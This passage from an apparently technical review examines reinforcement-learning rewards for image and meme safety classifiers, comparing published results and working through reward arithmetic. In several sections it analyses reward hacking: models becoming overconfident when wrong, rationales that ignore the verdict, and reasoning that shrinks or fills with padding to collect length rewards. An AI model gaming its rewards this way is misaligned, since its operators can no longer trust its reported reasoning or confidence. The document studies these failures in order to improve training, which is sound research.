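Measuring what the reward adds requires comparing each system with its own supervised version. Zhu and colleagues report this comparison for GuardReasoner-Omni on 24 benchmarks for harmful requests and eight for harmful responses. The scores are F1 for the harmful class, averaged over all test samples.

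| Training | 3B: requests | 3B: responses | 3B: tokens | 7B: requests | 7B: responses | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.3 | 71.5 | 278 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 280 |
| GRPO without length penalty | 86.2 | 71.4 | 281 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 280 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 86.2 | 72.8 | 177 | 86.4 | 72.9 | 177 |

The full reward added about one point at both sizes. The largest change was in length. The model wrote 36% to 37% fewer tokens and still scored slightly higher than after supervised training, so more than a third of the text in the supervised model's answers was unnecessary for its verdicts.

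In Liu and colleagues' bar charts, the complete GuardReasoner-VL system scores highest at both three and seven billion parameters, and removing the length term, the shrinking clipping range or the combined samples lowers the score. Across eight benchmarks for harmful requests, the finished models reached F1 scores of 78.7 and 79.1, up from 53.5 and 56.5 before training. Most of the training data was used in the supervised stage, so the gains of 25 and 23 points don't measure how much the reward contributed.

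*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its seven-billion-parameter guard, SafeGuard-VL, takes an image and a written policy as input. In the supervised stage, the guard learns to describe about 100,000 images, including the unsafe details that the original model tended to leave out. GRPO then rewards it for labelling images correctly under a given policy. On UnsafeBench, a set of images in nine categories of harm, its F1 rose from 67.0 after the supervised stage to 72.2 after GRPO. The supervised stage contained no classification, so the 5.2-point gain includes the benefit of practising the task for the first time, which label-only fine-tuning might also have provided.

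A second experiment avoids this problem. Piao and colleagues skipped the description stage and applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used the same data as QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard trained by supervised fine-tuning. The data come from LlavaGuard, a collection of images with safety labels.

| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | UnsafeBench | Edited image pairs | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
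| Untrained | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Supervised (QwenGuard-7B) | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

Supervised training did much better on the test that came with the training data, but GRPO did better on all the others. This may be partly because GRPO changed the model less, so the model forgot less of what it already knew. Piao and colleagues also trained models on a policy under which every image is safe. Supervised training produced a model that always answered "safe" and scored an F1 of zero on the other four policies. GRPO raised accuracy on the training policy only from 47% to 50%, and scores on the other policies hardly changed.

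The evidence that an outcome reward adds much is weaker for memes. Cheng and colleagues report that DR-HM reaches 84.7% accuracy on FHM, the same as trained human annotators. But their system also uses a six-step procedure for writing training rationales and two stages of supervised training, so the result can't be attributed to the outcome reward alone. Mei and colleagues found that plain GRPO performed worse than supervised fine-tuning on hateful memes, which led them to develop the richer rewards of ExPO-HM.

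### Why the reasoning stays free

An outcome reward constrains the rationale only through the verdict. For an item $x$ with the correct label $y^*$, the model's chance of earning the reward is

$$P(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{r} \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, r),$$

where the sum runs over all rationales $r$ that the model could write. Two models with the same total get the same average reward, however different their rationales. One of them could write the same stock sentence about every item and decide by other means. If both always give the right verdict, both have the highest possible reward, and training has no reason to prefer either.

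This is true of any task with a reward for the final answer, but it matters more when there are only two possible answers, because a random guess between "harmful" and "benign" is right half the time. In mathematics, for which DeepSeek developed GRPO, a guess is rarely right.

Suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts interpret the image and text together and are right 95% of the time, while the other 60 guess between two labels and are right half the time. Then 38 interpretations and 30 guesses are rewarded, so 44% of the rewarded rationales come from guesses. If a guess were right only 1% of the time, as it might be for a numerical answer, that share would be under 2%. In the two-label case, GRPO gives a rationale that ends in a lucky guess the same advantage as the best one in the group, and raises the probability of every word in it, including any invented details about the image.

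### When sound reasoning would win anyway

Developers often argue that rewarding the verdict also improves the reasoning. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) describes a meme detector trained with GRPO on rewards for both the label and the reasoning. It argues that supervised training makes a model imitate given steps, while reinforcement learning lets it explore better ones. It also claims that rewarding correct decisions about harm "anchors the reasoning process".

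The calculation above gives some support for this. With 68% of the rollouts right, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.69 and a wrong one −1.46. The sound rollouts are nearly always right, so their average advantage is +0.58. The guesses are right half the time, so theirs is −0.39. A single update may reinforce nonsense, but over thousands of items, training makes it less likely. If reading the image and text together is the most accurate way to answer, the model that earns the most reward will read them together.

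In the example, the sound rollouts only had to be right more often than guesses. It is much harder to be right more often than a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes along with the label without being the reason for it. If the 60 unsound rollouts use a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the averages shrink to +0.11 and −0.07. If the shortcut is right more often than the sound reading, training favours the shortcut. This could easily happen with memes, which are hard to interpret. Trained annotators matched the FHM labels 84.7% of the time, so on a dataset with labels like these, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time would get more reward than reading the memes as well as people do.

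So the training items have to include enough cases in which each available shortcut fails. FHM's near-twins are such cases, but a model doesn't necessarily learn from them just because some are included. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* found that its supervised models did poorly on these items, especially the "text confounders", even though the training set contained them, so it repeated those items more often in training. Their frequency also matters when a model is trained with a reward. If only one item in 20 contradicts a shortcut, a model that follows the shortcut still earns the reward on 95% of items.

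For a reward on the verdict to improve the rationales, the labels must also be reliable, and the starting model must already produce some sound rationales. The written rationale must also influence the verdict. Otherwise the model can learn to give better verdicts without writing better rationales.

Ordinary test scores don't show whether these conditions held. Suppose 95% of the training items that show banknotes are labeled harmful, and the test items come from the same collection. A detector that labels every item with banknotes harmful gets 95% of those test items right, and so does a careful reader who makes a mistake on one item in 20. Only items like the wallet with two 100-dollar bills distinguish the two, and the test set has few of those.

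Test sets often share a source with the training data. In GuardReasoner-VL's evaluation on harmful requests, about 85% of the test samples come from datasets that also supplied training samples. Only three of the eight benchmarks come from elsewhere. The seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 91.6 to 98.3 and from 57.2 to 71.0 on two of them, and fell from 100 to 99.0 on the third. This suggests that much of what the model learned about text carries over to new datasets. All three benchmarks contain only text, so they don't test whether it reads images and text together.

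The edited image pairs in Piao and colleagues' evaluation provide a more direct test. An image editor changed only the unsafe part of each picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, so a model can no longer infer the label from the general look of the scene. Under the outcome reward, the model gained almost 21 points on UnsafeBench but lost three on these pairs, where its score fell slightly under each of the five policies. This would be expected if the reward had mostly strengthened judgements based on the overall scene. When the researchers added the same kind of editing to the training images without changing the reward, the score rose from 45.6 to 49.4, just above the untrained model's 48.7. The benchmark has only 62 pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

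## Finer labels and certainty as rewards

Mei and colleagues designed ExPO-HM (ICLR 2026) after plain GRPO gave disappointing results on hateful memes. In the plain GRPO setup, they first trained Qwen2.5-VL on detailed labels, then applied GRPO with rewards for the format and the verdict. The three-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of 63.4 on FHM, while a model of the same size trained only to output labels reached 71.9. At seven billion parameters, the gap was only half a point (74.5 against 75.0), but GRPO was still much worse at identifying the group under attack (64.5 against 71.1).

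Mei and colleagues give two reasons. First, the explanations often missed the target or the type of attack. In one meme, a wheelchair illustrates a joke about the hardest part of a vegetable to eat. The GRPO model's explanation mentioned the wheelchair, called the caption a play on words and classified the meme as benign. It left out that "vegetable" is an insult to disabled people. Second, a yes-or-no reward provides too little information. It marks the verdict as wrong without indicating that the mistake involves disability. Human moderators learn from a manual that names and defines the violations, not from yes-or-no labels.

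### Categories before verdicts

ExPO-HM's warm start puts such a manual into the prompt. For FHM, the researchers turned the annotation guidelines into two lists, one of seven types of attack and one of five protected characteristics, with a short definition of each entry. "Dehumanizing", for example, means presenting a group as subhuman. Each prompt contains a meme and one of the lists, and the model learns to output the categories that apply, or "benign". It doesn't learn to write rationales at this stage.

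GRPO then trains the model on tasks in a fixed order, called a curriculum. For the first half of the training steps, the model explains each meme and names its categories. In the second half, it names categories for half of the data and gives a plain verdict of hateful or benign for the other half. The reward for categories gives partial credit and penalises naming too many. Other schedules worked about as well, as long as the categories came first.

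Finer labels make lucky guesses rarer. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 rollouts guessed between two labels, and guesses produced 44% of the rewarded rationales. With eight possible answers and one correct, a random guess would succeed 12.5% of the time, and guesses would produce 16% of the rewarded rationales. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a rationale that misdescribes the picture can earn it by naming the right category.

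Mei and colleagues compared five warm starts for the seven-billion-parameter model on FHM. The table gives macro-F1 for the verdict before and after the rest of ExPO-HM's training. The last column is GPT-4o mini's rating, out of 10, of how closely the final model's rationales match human-written ones.

| Warm start | F1 before GRPO | F1 after GRPO | Rationale rating after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
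| None | 65.9 | 73.3 | 5.2 |
| Hateful or benign | 74.1 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Human-written rationales | 72.2 | 79.2 | 5.7 |
| Categories | 72.5 | 78.9 | 5.6 |
| Categories with manual | 74.3 | 81.1 | 6.2 |

The yes-or-no warm start gave nearly the best results before GRPO but almost no benefit afterwards. In MuPHI, by contrast, Saha and colleagues gained more than ten points by fine-tuning on labels before GRPO. The tasks may explain the difference. ExPO-HM's GRPO stage begins with categories, which a model trained on yes-or-no labels has not been trained to give. Saha and colleagues' model gave the same kind of verdict during GRPO as it had already learned to give.

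More detailed labels also reveal errors that checking the verdict alone would miss. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) annotates 4,418 harmful memes with the category of target, the specific target, the words that refer to it and the region of the image where it appears. An answer counts as correct only if the verdict and all of these details are right. The paper's training raised the share of harmful memes that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly from 17.6% to 52.5%.

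The HarmTrace reward scores the verdict and the target details separately, and scores the details only for harmful memes that the model has labelled correctly. It also compares each set of details with an imaginary perfect answer. Suppose four rollouts have the right verdict and each scores 0.5 out of 1 for the details. Plain GRPO would give those four scores zero advantage because they are equal. Adding a perfect score of 1 raises the mean to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so each rollout gets −0.5 for its details. If the other four rollouts in the group had the wrong verdict, the right verdict adds +1, for a total of +0.5. The update still favours the right verdict, but less strongly than it would if the details were complete.

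### A reward for being certain

HarmTrace needs people to annotate every detail. ExPO-HM's last component needs no annotations beyond the labels. The idea is that good reasoning should lead to a sharp and correct decision, while poor reasoning leaves the model confused. After the model writes a rationale $r$ for a meme $x$, it gives each possible verdict $y$ a probability. Conditional decision entropy (CDE) measures how spread out these probabilities are:

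$$h = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

With two possible answers and natural logarithms, $h$ is 0 if the model is fully certain and 0.69 if it gives each answer 50%. The reward depends on $h$ and on whether the verdict is right:

$$R_{CDE} = \begin{cases} w & \text{right, } h \le a \\ w\,\dfrac{b-h}{b-a} & \text{right, } a < h < b \\ 0 & \text{right, } h \ge b \end{cases} \qquad R_{CDE} = \begin{cases} -\rho w & \text{wrong, } h \le a \\ w\,\dfrac{h-a}{b-a} & \text{wrong, } a < h < b \\ w & \text{wrong, } h \ge b \end{cases}$$

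The default values are $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$, $w = 0.2$ and a penalty factor $\rho = 0.25$. An entropy of 0.1 nats corresponds to a certainty of about 98%, and 0.5 nats to about 80%. An appendix to the paper uses bits, which would put the thresholds at 98.7% and 89%.

The full reward adds one point for the correct format and one for a right verdict. The printed equations apply the weight $w$ twice, once in the formula for $R_{CDE}$ and again in the formula for the total. Taken literally, this shrinks the largest bonus from 0.2 to 0.04. But the text describes $w$ as the maximum contribution, which fits a single weight, so anyone reproducing the method should check the released code. The table shows both readings for an answer in the correct format.

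| Verdict | Certainty | $h$ | $R_{CDE}$ | Total, $w$ once | Total, $w$ twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 99% | 0.06 | +0.20 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| Right | 90% | 0.33 | +0.09 | 2.09 | 2.02 |
| Right | 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wrong | 99% | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0.33 | +0.11 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0.61 | +0.20 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Under the single weight, a hesitant right verdict still scores 0.8 more than a hesitant wrong one, even though only the wrong one gets a bonus, so the model has no reason to give wrong answers on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model answering wrongly because its confidence is then easier to get right. Here that would happen if $w$ were above 1, but Mei and colleagues found that performance already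 suffered above 0.5.

The entropy term matters most when all rollouts have the same verdict, because plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If all eight rollouts are right, six with 99% certainty and two with 70%, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Doubling or halving $w$ would not change these advantages, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The ambiguity about $w$ therefore only affects groups with mixed verdicts.

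If all eight rollouts are wrong, the less certain ones get a positive advantage. This could help the model move away from a mistake, since rationales that cast doubt on the wrong verdict become more likely. But every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces the wrong verdict at the end.

### Results on three datasets

Mei and colleagues tested ExPO-HM on FHM, MAMI (a dataset of misogynistic memes) and PrideMM (memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement). The table gives the results for models with seven billion parameters. Scores for the yes-or-no verdicts are macro-F1, and the rest are micro-F1, which pools the counts of all categories and so gives common categories more weight.

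| Task | Labels only | GRPO | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHM: hateful or benign | 75.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| FHM: type of attack | 64.7 | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| FHM: group attacked | 71.1 | 64.5 | 77.2 |
| MAMI: misogynous or benign | 78.1 | 76.8 | 82.3 |
| MAMI: type of misogyny | 63.1 | 63.7 | 73.0 |
| PrideMM: hateful or benign | 75.6 | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| PrideMM: stance | 60.2 | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| PrideMM: target | 61.0 | 60.1 | 65.1 |

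ExPO-HM is ahead on every task. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both had the same detailed labels and computing budget. At three billion parameters, ExPO-HM also beat label-only training on all three yes-or-no tasks, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Its lead over the best earlier detector, RA-HMD, is much smaller. RA-HMD, which looks up similar memes and writes no rationale before its verdict, scored 80.2, 81.0 and 77.8 on the yes-or-no tasks. ExPO-HM leads it by 0.9 points on FHM, where the test set has 1,000 memes and sampling error alone is about 2.4 points either way.

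ProKDA, which teaches background knowledge and verdicts in separate stages, later beat ExPO-HM on FHM, scoring 83.4 at seven billion parameters. At three billion, Xu and colleagues' scores for ProKDA are well above ExPO-HM's on FHM (80.2 against 74.7), but below them on MAMI (78.1 against 80.7) and level with them on PrideMM. Separate stages therefore don't always beat training a model to explain and decide together.

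To see what each part of ExPO-HM contributes, Mei and colleagues added them one at a time to the seven-billion-parameter model on FHM:

| Training | Verdict F1 | Attack F1 | Rationale rating | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| + policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| + categories first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| + entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

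The manual improved recognition of attack types the most, and the entropy reward improved the verdict the most. Putting categories first nearly doubled the average length of answers to the yes-or-no question, from 28 to 52 tokens. Almost 90% of the fall in entropy happened before the researchers began rewarding certainty. Because they added the parts in only one order, it is unclear whether the entropy reward would help without the manual and the curriculum.

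### Do certain verdicts come with better rationales?

Across all the systems in the paper, lower entropy went with higher ratings from GPT-4o mini. The correlation was −0.78 over 60 results, which came from 20 set-ups, each trained or run with three random seeds. Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that entropy can be used as a proxy for the quality of reasoning.

The correlation is between systems, so it doesn't show whether the more certain of two rationales for the same meme is better. More suitable training could easily make a system both more certain and better at writing rationales, without one causing the other. Model size matters as well. The untrained seven-billion-parameter model and the three-billion-parameter GRPO model had nearly the same entropy (0.33 and 0.32), but their rationales scored 5.0 and 3.8.

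The ratings also depend on the verdict. All the memes with human-written rationales are hateful, and GPT-4o mini saw the detector's verdict along with its explanation. Rewording the prompt to cap the rating at 2 points when the detector had called the meme benign hardly changed the scores. So part of the correlation may only mean that more certain systems recognised more of the hateful memes.

Human raters also preferred ExPO-HM. Three annotators judged each example and found that the verdict followed from the rationale in 100% of ExPO-HM's answers and 96% of GRPO's. Average helpfulness rose from 1.6 to 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where a rationale rated 2 needs major edits before a moderator could use it and one rated 3 needs only light edits. Most of ExPO-HM's rationales would presumably still need major edits.

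A model can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. One hateful meme shows dogs with a caption that calls them a group of men. ExPO-HM correctly judged it hateful, partly because it considered using a dog to represent men "speciesism", a prejudice against animals. The meme actually insults the men by comparing them to dogs, but a reward for a correct and certain verdict does not penalize this mistake.

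### Certainty when the verdict is wrong

The entropy reward is meant to make the model certain when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. On FHM's validation set, ExPO-HM's average entropy was 0.019 for right verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones, which Mei and colleagues describe as a clear separation. GRPO's average entropy was higher for right verdicts (0.278) than for wrong ones (0.226).

But an average entropy of 0.048 is still very low, equivalent to about 99% certainty in a single verdict. Because entropy can't be negative, more than half of the wrong verdicts must have fallen below 0.1, where the reward penalises them. Fewer than one in ten can have reached 0.5, where a wrong verdict earns the full bonus. If a platform used this certainty to decide which memes a person should check, most of the errors would go unchecked. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) warns of this problem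 in systems that route answers by confidence.

Mei and colleagues also report Brier scores, the average squared distance between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct label. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. At seven billion parameters, ExPO-HM scored 0.214 and GRPO scored 0.287. At three billion, they scored 0.283 and 0.441. (The 0.590 that the paper's text compares with 0.283 is the untrained model's score.) A model that was always fully certain and right 81% of the time would score 0.19, so ExPO-HM's better score may come mainly from being right more often.

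Wrong verdicts may stay certain because the average reward rises with certainty even when the rationale leaves the label in doubt. Suppose that, given the rationale, "hateful" has a 60% chance of being the correct label. A model that answers "hateful" 60% of the time earns 0.62 on average, excluding the format point. At 80% it earns 0.65, and at 99% it earns 0.70. Most of the increase comes from the reward for the verdict, because always choosing the more likely label is right most often. The entropy term doesn't offset this increase, since it adds about 0.10 at both 60% and 99%.

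Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a similar problem in mathematics and programming, where rewarding correct answers made models far too confident in their wrong ones. They argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibrated confidence, and their method separates the two.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence as a number and adds a Brier score penalty to the reward for correctness. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.39 for stating 99%, so it earns more reward by stating its confidence accurately. A meme detector could be trained with the same reward and could then show moderators its confidence with each verdict.

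Honest confidence is harder to define for memes that people disagree about. If 60% of annotators call a meme hateful, the detector should arguably be 60% certain. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested a similar idea on ChaosNLI, a text dataset that records how annotators' labels were split. In theory, a Brier reward favours matching the split, while rewarding sampled answers favours the most common label. The choice of reward made no robust difference when the researchers trained a small language model's reasoning, but the Brier score did matter when they trained the answer probabilities directly.

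### Removing or swapping the explanation

Conditional decision entropy has a more basic weakness as a measure of reasoning. The model sees the meme as well as the rationale when it gives its verdict, so its certainty can come entirely from the meme. A detector that has learned to call anything with banknotes harmful may be 99% certain about the printer item whatever rationale it writes. Every rationale then earns the full bonus, including the one with the invented masked man. A rationale with an invented detail could even earn more than an accurate one, because a rationale that includes the possibility that the picture advertises a print shop might leave the model only 75% certain and so get no bonus.

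A rationale can also lower the entropy just by announcing the verdict. Once the model has written "so this meme is hateful", it will almost certainly give that verdict, however bad the argument was. The entropy can then be close to zero even when the model's verdict varies from one rationale to the next. For example, if eight of 16 rationales for the same meme end in "hateful" and eight in "benign", each with 99% certainty, the average entropy is only 0.06.

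A better test would measure the verdict twice more, first with the rationale removed and then with a different rationale in its place. Mei and colleagues report neither comparison. The invented figures below show how three detectors might respond to the printer item. The replacement rationale describes the picture as "financial empowerment".

| Detector | Probability of "harmful": own rationale | Rationale removed | Rationale swapped | Entropy in the three cases |
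|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its rationale | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Weighs rationale and meme | 99% | 70% | 40% | 0.06, 0.61, 0.67 |
| Follows any rationale | 99% | 70% | 1% | 0.06, 0.61, 0.06 |

ExPO-HM gives all three detectors the same reward. Removing the rationale separates the detector that ignores it from the other two. Swapping the rationale separates those two, because entropy rises to 0.67 for the detector that weighs both sources but stays at 0.06 for the one that follows any rationale. Entropy is the same whether the probability of "harmful" is 99% or 1%, so only the probability shows that the last detector reversed its verdict.

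One could turn the comparison into a reward by subtracting the entropy with the rationale from the entropy without it. The detector that ignores its rationale would then earn 0 and the other two 0.55. But a model could also raise this reward by becoming less certain when the rationale is missing, without reasoning any better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that subtracting a baseline in this way doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the answer. A rationale that mentions the masked man would also earn the reward if the mention made the model more certain, so a separate check against the image would still be needed.

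## Rewarding the wording of the rationale

ExPO-HM's entropy reward depends on how certain the model is, and the content of the rationale affects it only indirectly. A program can also score the rationale's text directly, without a second model to interpret it, by comparing it with a reference explanation or searching it for words that a good explanation would probably contain. Both checks take little enough compute to run on every rollout, and neither requires interpreting the meme.

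### What the similarity measures count

Researchers developed the usual measures of similarity to compare machine translations and summaries with versions written by people.

- BLEU counts how many of a text's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in the reference. It lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference.
- ROUGE is a family of measures. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.
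- METEOR pairs individual words in the two texts, and can also pair words with the same stem or synonyms.
- BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then averages how similar each word is to its closest match in the other text.

In its original form, METEOR is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right),$$

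where $P$ is the share of the text's words that have a match, $R$ is the share of the reference's words that have one, $m$ is the number of matches and $c$ is the number of unbroken runs they form. The second factor lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

Suppose the reference for the printer item is "The caption makes printing fake money look like a smart way to get rich." The table shows the scores for two possible rationales when only exact matches count.

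| Rationale | METEOR | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The caption makes printing fake money look like a stupid way to get rich." | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| "Seen with these words, the picture turns counterfeiting into a clever route to wealth." | 0.11 | 0 | 0.21 |

The first rationale reverses the meaning of the reference but shares 13 of its 14 words. The second has the same meaning but shares only "the", "a" and "to". Even if METEOR's synonym list paired "clever" with "smart" and "route" with "way", the second rationale would score only 0.35. BERTScore would give it more credit, because words such as "wealth" and "rich" have similar vectors. But "smart" and "stupid" also have similar vectors, because they appear in similar contexts, so the first rationale would probably still score higher.

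### METEOR as part of the reward

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, added METEOR to a GRPO reward for FHM. Their model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, first writes private reasoning, then a label and an explanation for the reader. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{format} + 0.4\,R_{label} + 0.05\,R_{length} + 0.05\,R_{METEOR}.$$

The METEOR term compares the explanation with a human-verified reference. The length term is $\exp(-(L-100)^2/(2 \cdot 20^2))$, where $L$ is the number of words in the explanation, so it is highest at 100 words. Being 20 words over or under lowers the total reward by 0.020. Raising METEOR from 0.4 to 0.6, which would be a large improvement, adds only 0.010.

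METEOR also gives the decisive word no special weight. In a 100-word explanation of the printer item, matching the reference's "counterfeiting" raises the score by about 0.01, as much as matching "image" or "the". Supervised training on rationales also dilutes the decisive word's influence, but it penalises the model more when the model assigns a low probability to a reference word.

A follow-up paper, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to ArMeme, a dataset of 5,725 Arabic memes with four labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations for both datasets, and human annotators checked them. The new reward weights are 0.35 each for format and label, 0.12 for METEOR, 0.08 for the length of the explanation and 0.10 for the length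 of the private reasoning.

The table gives scores before and after GRPO for several warm starts. "Finer labels" are the type of attack and the attacked group in FHM, and propaganda techniques in ArMeme. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning for both datasets. The untrained model's scores come from prompting it to reason step by step.

| Warm start | FHM macro-F1 | FHM METEOR | ArMeme macro-F1 | ArMeme METEOR |
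|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 → 75 | 0.20 → 0.47 | 28 → 33 | 0.17 → 0.42 |
| Labels and explanations | 75 → 78 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 43 → 58 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| + finer labels | 77 → 79 | 0.48 → 0.52 | 51 → 56 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| + example reasoning | 78 → 79 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 54 → 58 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| Same, with reward for longer reasoning | 78 → 80 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 54 → 60 | 0.43 → 0.44 |

GRPO improved the labels from every starting point. Kmainasi and colleagues tested the gains over supervised training by resampling the test memes, and all but the one-point gain on FHM in the fourth row were statistically significant. Each result comes from a single training run, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs. Neither paper reports a run without the METEOR term, so the gains can't be attributed to it.

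The explanations changed less after a warm start. On FHM, METEOR rose by 0.02 to 0.04, while BERTScore, which was not part of the reward, stayed the same in two cases and fell from 0.77 to 0.76 in the third. If the explanations had come much closer to the references in meaning, BERTScore should have risen too. On ArMeme, both measures rose substantially when training started from the weakest supervised model, whose explanations had been poor.

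Similarity to a reference also depends on style. Among the untrained models that Kmainasi and colleagues tested on FHM, GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning had the highest macro-F1 (71.9) and the lowest METEOR (0.07). They suggest that such reasoning moves explanations away from the concise style of the references. A model with a low METEOR score may therefore still have understood the meme.

A model's rationale can also overlap heavily with the reference even when the model has misunderstood the meme. One ArMeme example uses two pictures of wrestlers to joke that private schools require parents to buy notebooks, covers and pens, while public schools only suggest buying books. Before GRPO, the model described the wrestlers, listed the same supplies and recognised the humour, much as the reference does. But it misread the Arabic word for "private" as a name, "Al Ahly", and concluded that the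 meme was propaganda criticising the government. After GRPO, it interpreted the comparison correctly.

In an FHM example, GRPO corrected the label but left the explanation incomplete. The meme puts a joke about parents who are cousins over a photograph of a baby with a visible medical condition. The trained model called it hateful and mentioned genetic problems, but described only the baby's "distressed expression", not the condition that the joke mocks. The label reward can't detect this omission, and METEOR deducts little for it. Kmainasi and colleagues treat METEOR and BERTScore as measures of similarity, not of faithfulness or logical validity.

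### Shrinking reasoning on ArMeme

On ArMeme, the model's answers became much shorter during GRPO while the reward kept rising. Because the reward keeps the explanation near 100 words, most of the reduction must have come from the private reasoning. Kmainasi and colleagues had already seen a similar drop on FHM, in the model that started from GPT-4.1's reasoning. The METEOR term doesn't apply to the private reasoning, and the format term only requires that the answer include a reasoning section.

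The follow-up therefore added a reward for the length $L_{think}$ of the private reasoning:

$$R_{think} = \begin{cases} 1 & L_{think} \ge 150 \\ \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(L_{think}-150)^2}{2 \cdot 50^2}\right) & L_{think} < 150. \end{cases}$$

This gives a reward of 0.61 for 100 words and 0.01 for an empty section. Text beyond 150 words adds nothing to the reward. The reward kept the reasoning from shrinking, but 150 words of filler would earn as much as a careful analysis.

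Kmainasi and colleagues call the shrinkage reward hacking, because the model raised its reward without reasoning better. But much of the reasoning may have been unnecessary. In GuardReasoner-Omni, a length penalty removed more than a third of the text without reducing accuracy. On ArMeme, the new term raised macro-F1 from 57.7 to 59.7, but accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6% and METEOR stayed at 0.441. The longer reasoning may have helped with the rarer classes, but it didn't bring the explanations closer to the references.

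The one-point gain on FHM is even harder to interpret. The two papers report identical FHM scores without the new term, although they state different reward weights and training settings, so the gain may also reflect those other changes.

The follow-up also tried GRPO without labels or reference explanations. For each of 2,000 unlabelled memes per dataset, the program rewarded rollouts for agreeing with the majority, using the correct format and being long enough. The two length terms made up half of the maximum reward. This training raised macro-F1 on ArMeme from 59.7 to 61.2, but on FHM the share of hateful memes the model caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. METEOR changed by at most 0.01 on either dataset, even though it was no longer part of the reward. The model had already learned the style of the references, and nothing in the new reward discouraged that style.

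### Comparing only the interpretation

Much of a rationale is stock phrases and routine description, so *From Recognition to Reasoning* compares only the part that interprets the meme. Its dataset, MemeMind, combines 43,223 memes from five earlier datasets and adds new labels and written reasoning. GPT-4o drafted the annotations, two other models checked them, and experts corrected them. Each annotation contains a list of harm categories, an interpretation of the meme called a "caption", a discussion of each category and a final judgement.

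The caption has to explain how the image and text relate and supply any background knowledge the reader needs. For the printer item, it would have to mention the counterfeiting. The GRPO reward combines BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore to compare the model's caption with the reference. It adds the share of correct decisions on the five categories, a reward for the judgement at the end of the reasoning and a reward for the label.

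Restricting the comparison to the caption makes the decisive words a larger share of the text, but a caption that reverses the meaning can still score well. The category term also gives high scores to wrong answers. If a meme belongs to only one of the five categories of harm, a model that marks them all as "not applicable" still scores 0.8 out of 1.

The GRPO stage raised accuracy on MemeMind from 85.7% to 87.4% and F1 from 83.7 to 85.7. In ablations of the reasoning reward, removing the term for the final judgement hurt performance the most. The caption and category terms also helped, but less. GRPO failed to converge without the supervised stage that taught the model the structure of the annotations, because the program has to find each part before it can score it.

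The trained detector, MemeGuard, also produced text much closer to the references than a model with only supervised training. BLEU rose from 32.8 to 41.2, ROUGE-L from 42.6 to 52.4 and BERTScore from 0.81 to 0.91. Because the reward included the same kinds of measure, these gains show only that training raised what it rewarded. We would need an independent rating to establish that the interpretations improved.

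### Looking for words

A program can do without a reference explanation if it only searches for certain words. Saha and colleagues used this approach in the first version of their paper, in a method called MuPHIRM. The model writes a section describing the image and text, a section drawing an inference from them and a verdict. An evidence reward then checks the rationale for words from several lists:

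$$R_{evidence} = \max\big(-0.5,\ \min(1,\ 0.3V + 0.3T + 0.35B + 0.15A - 0.3G)\big).$$

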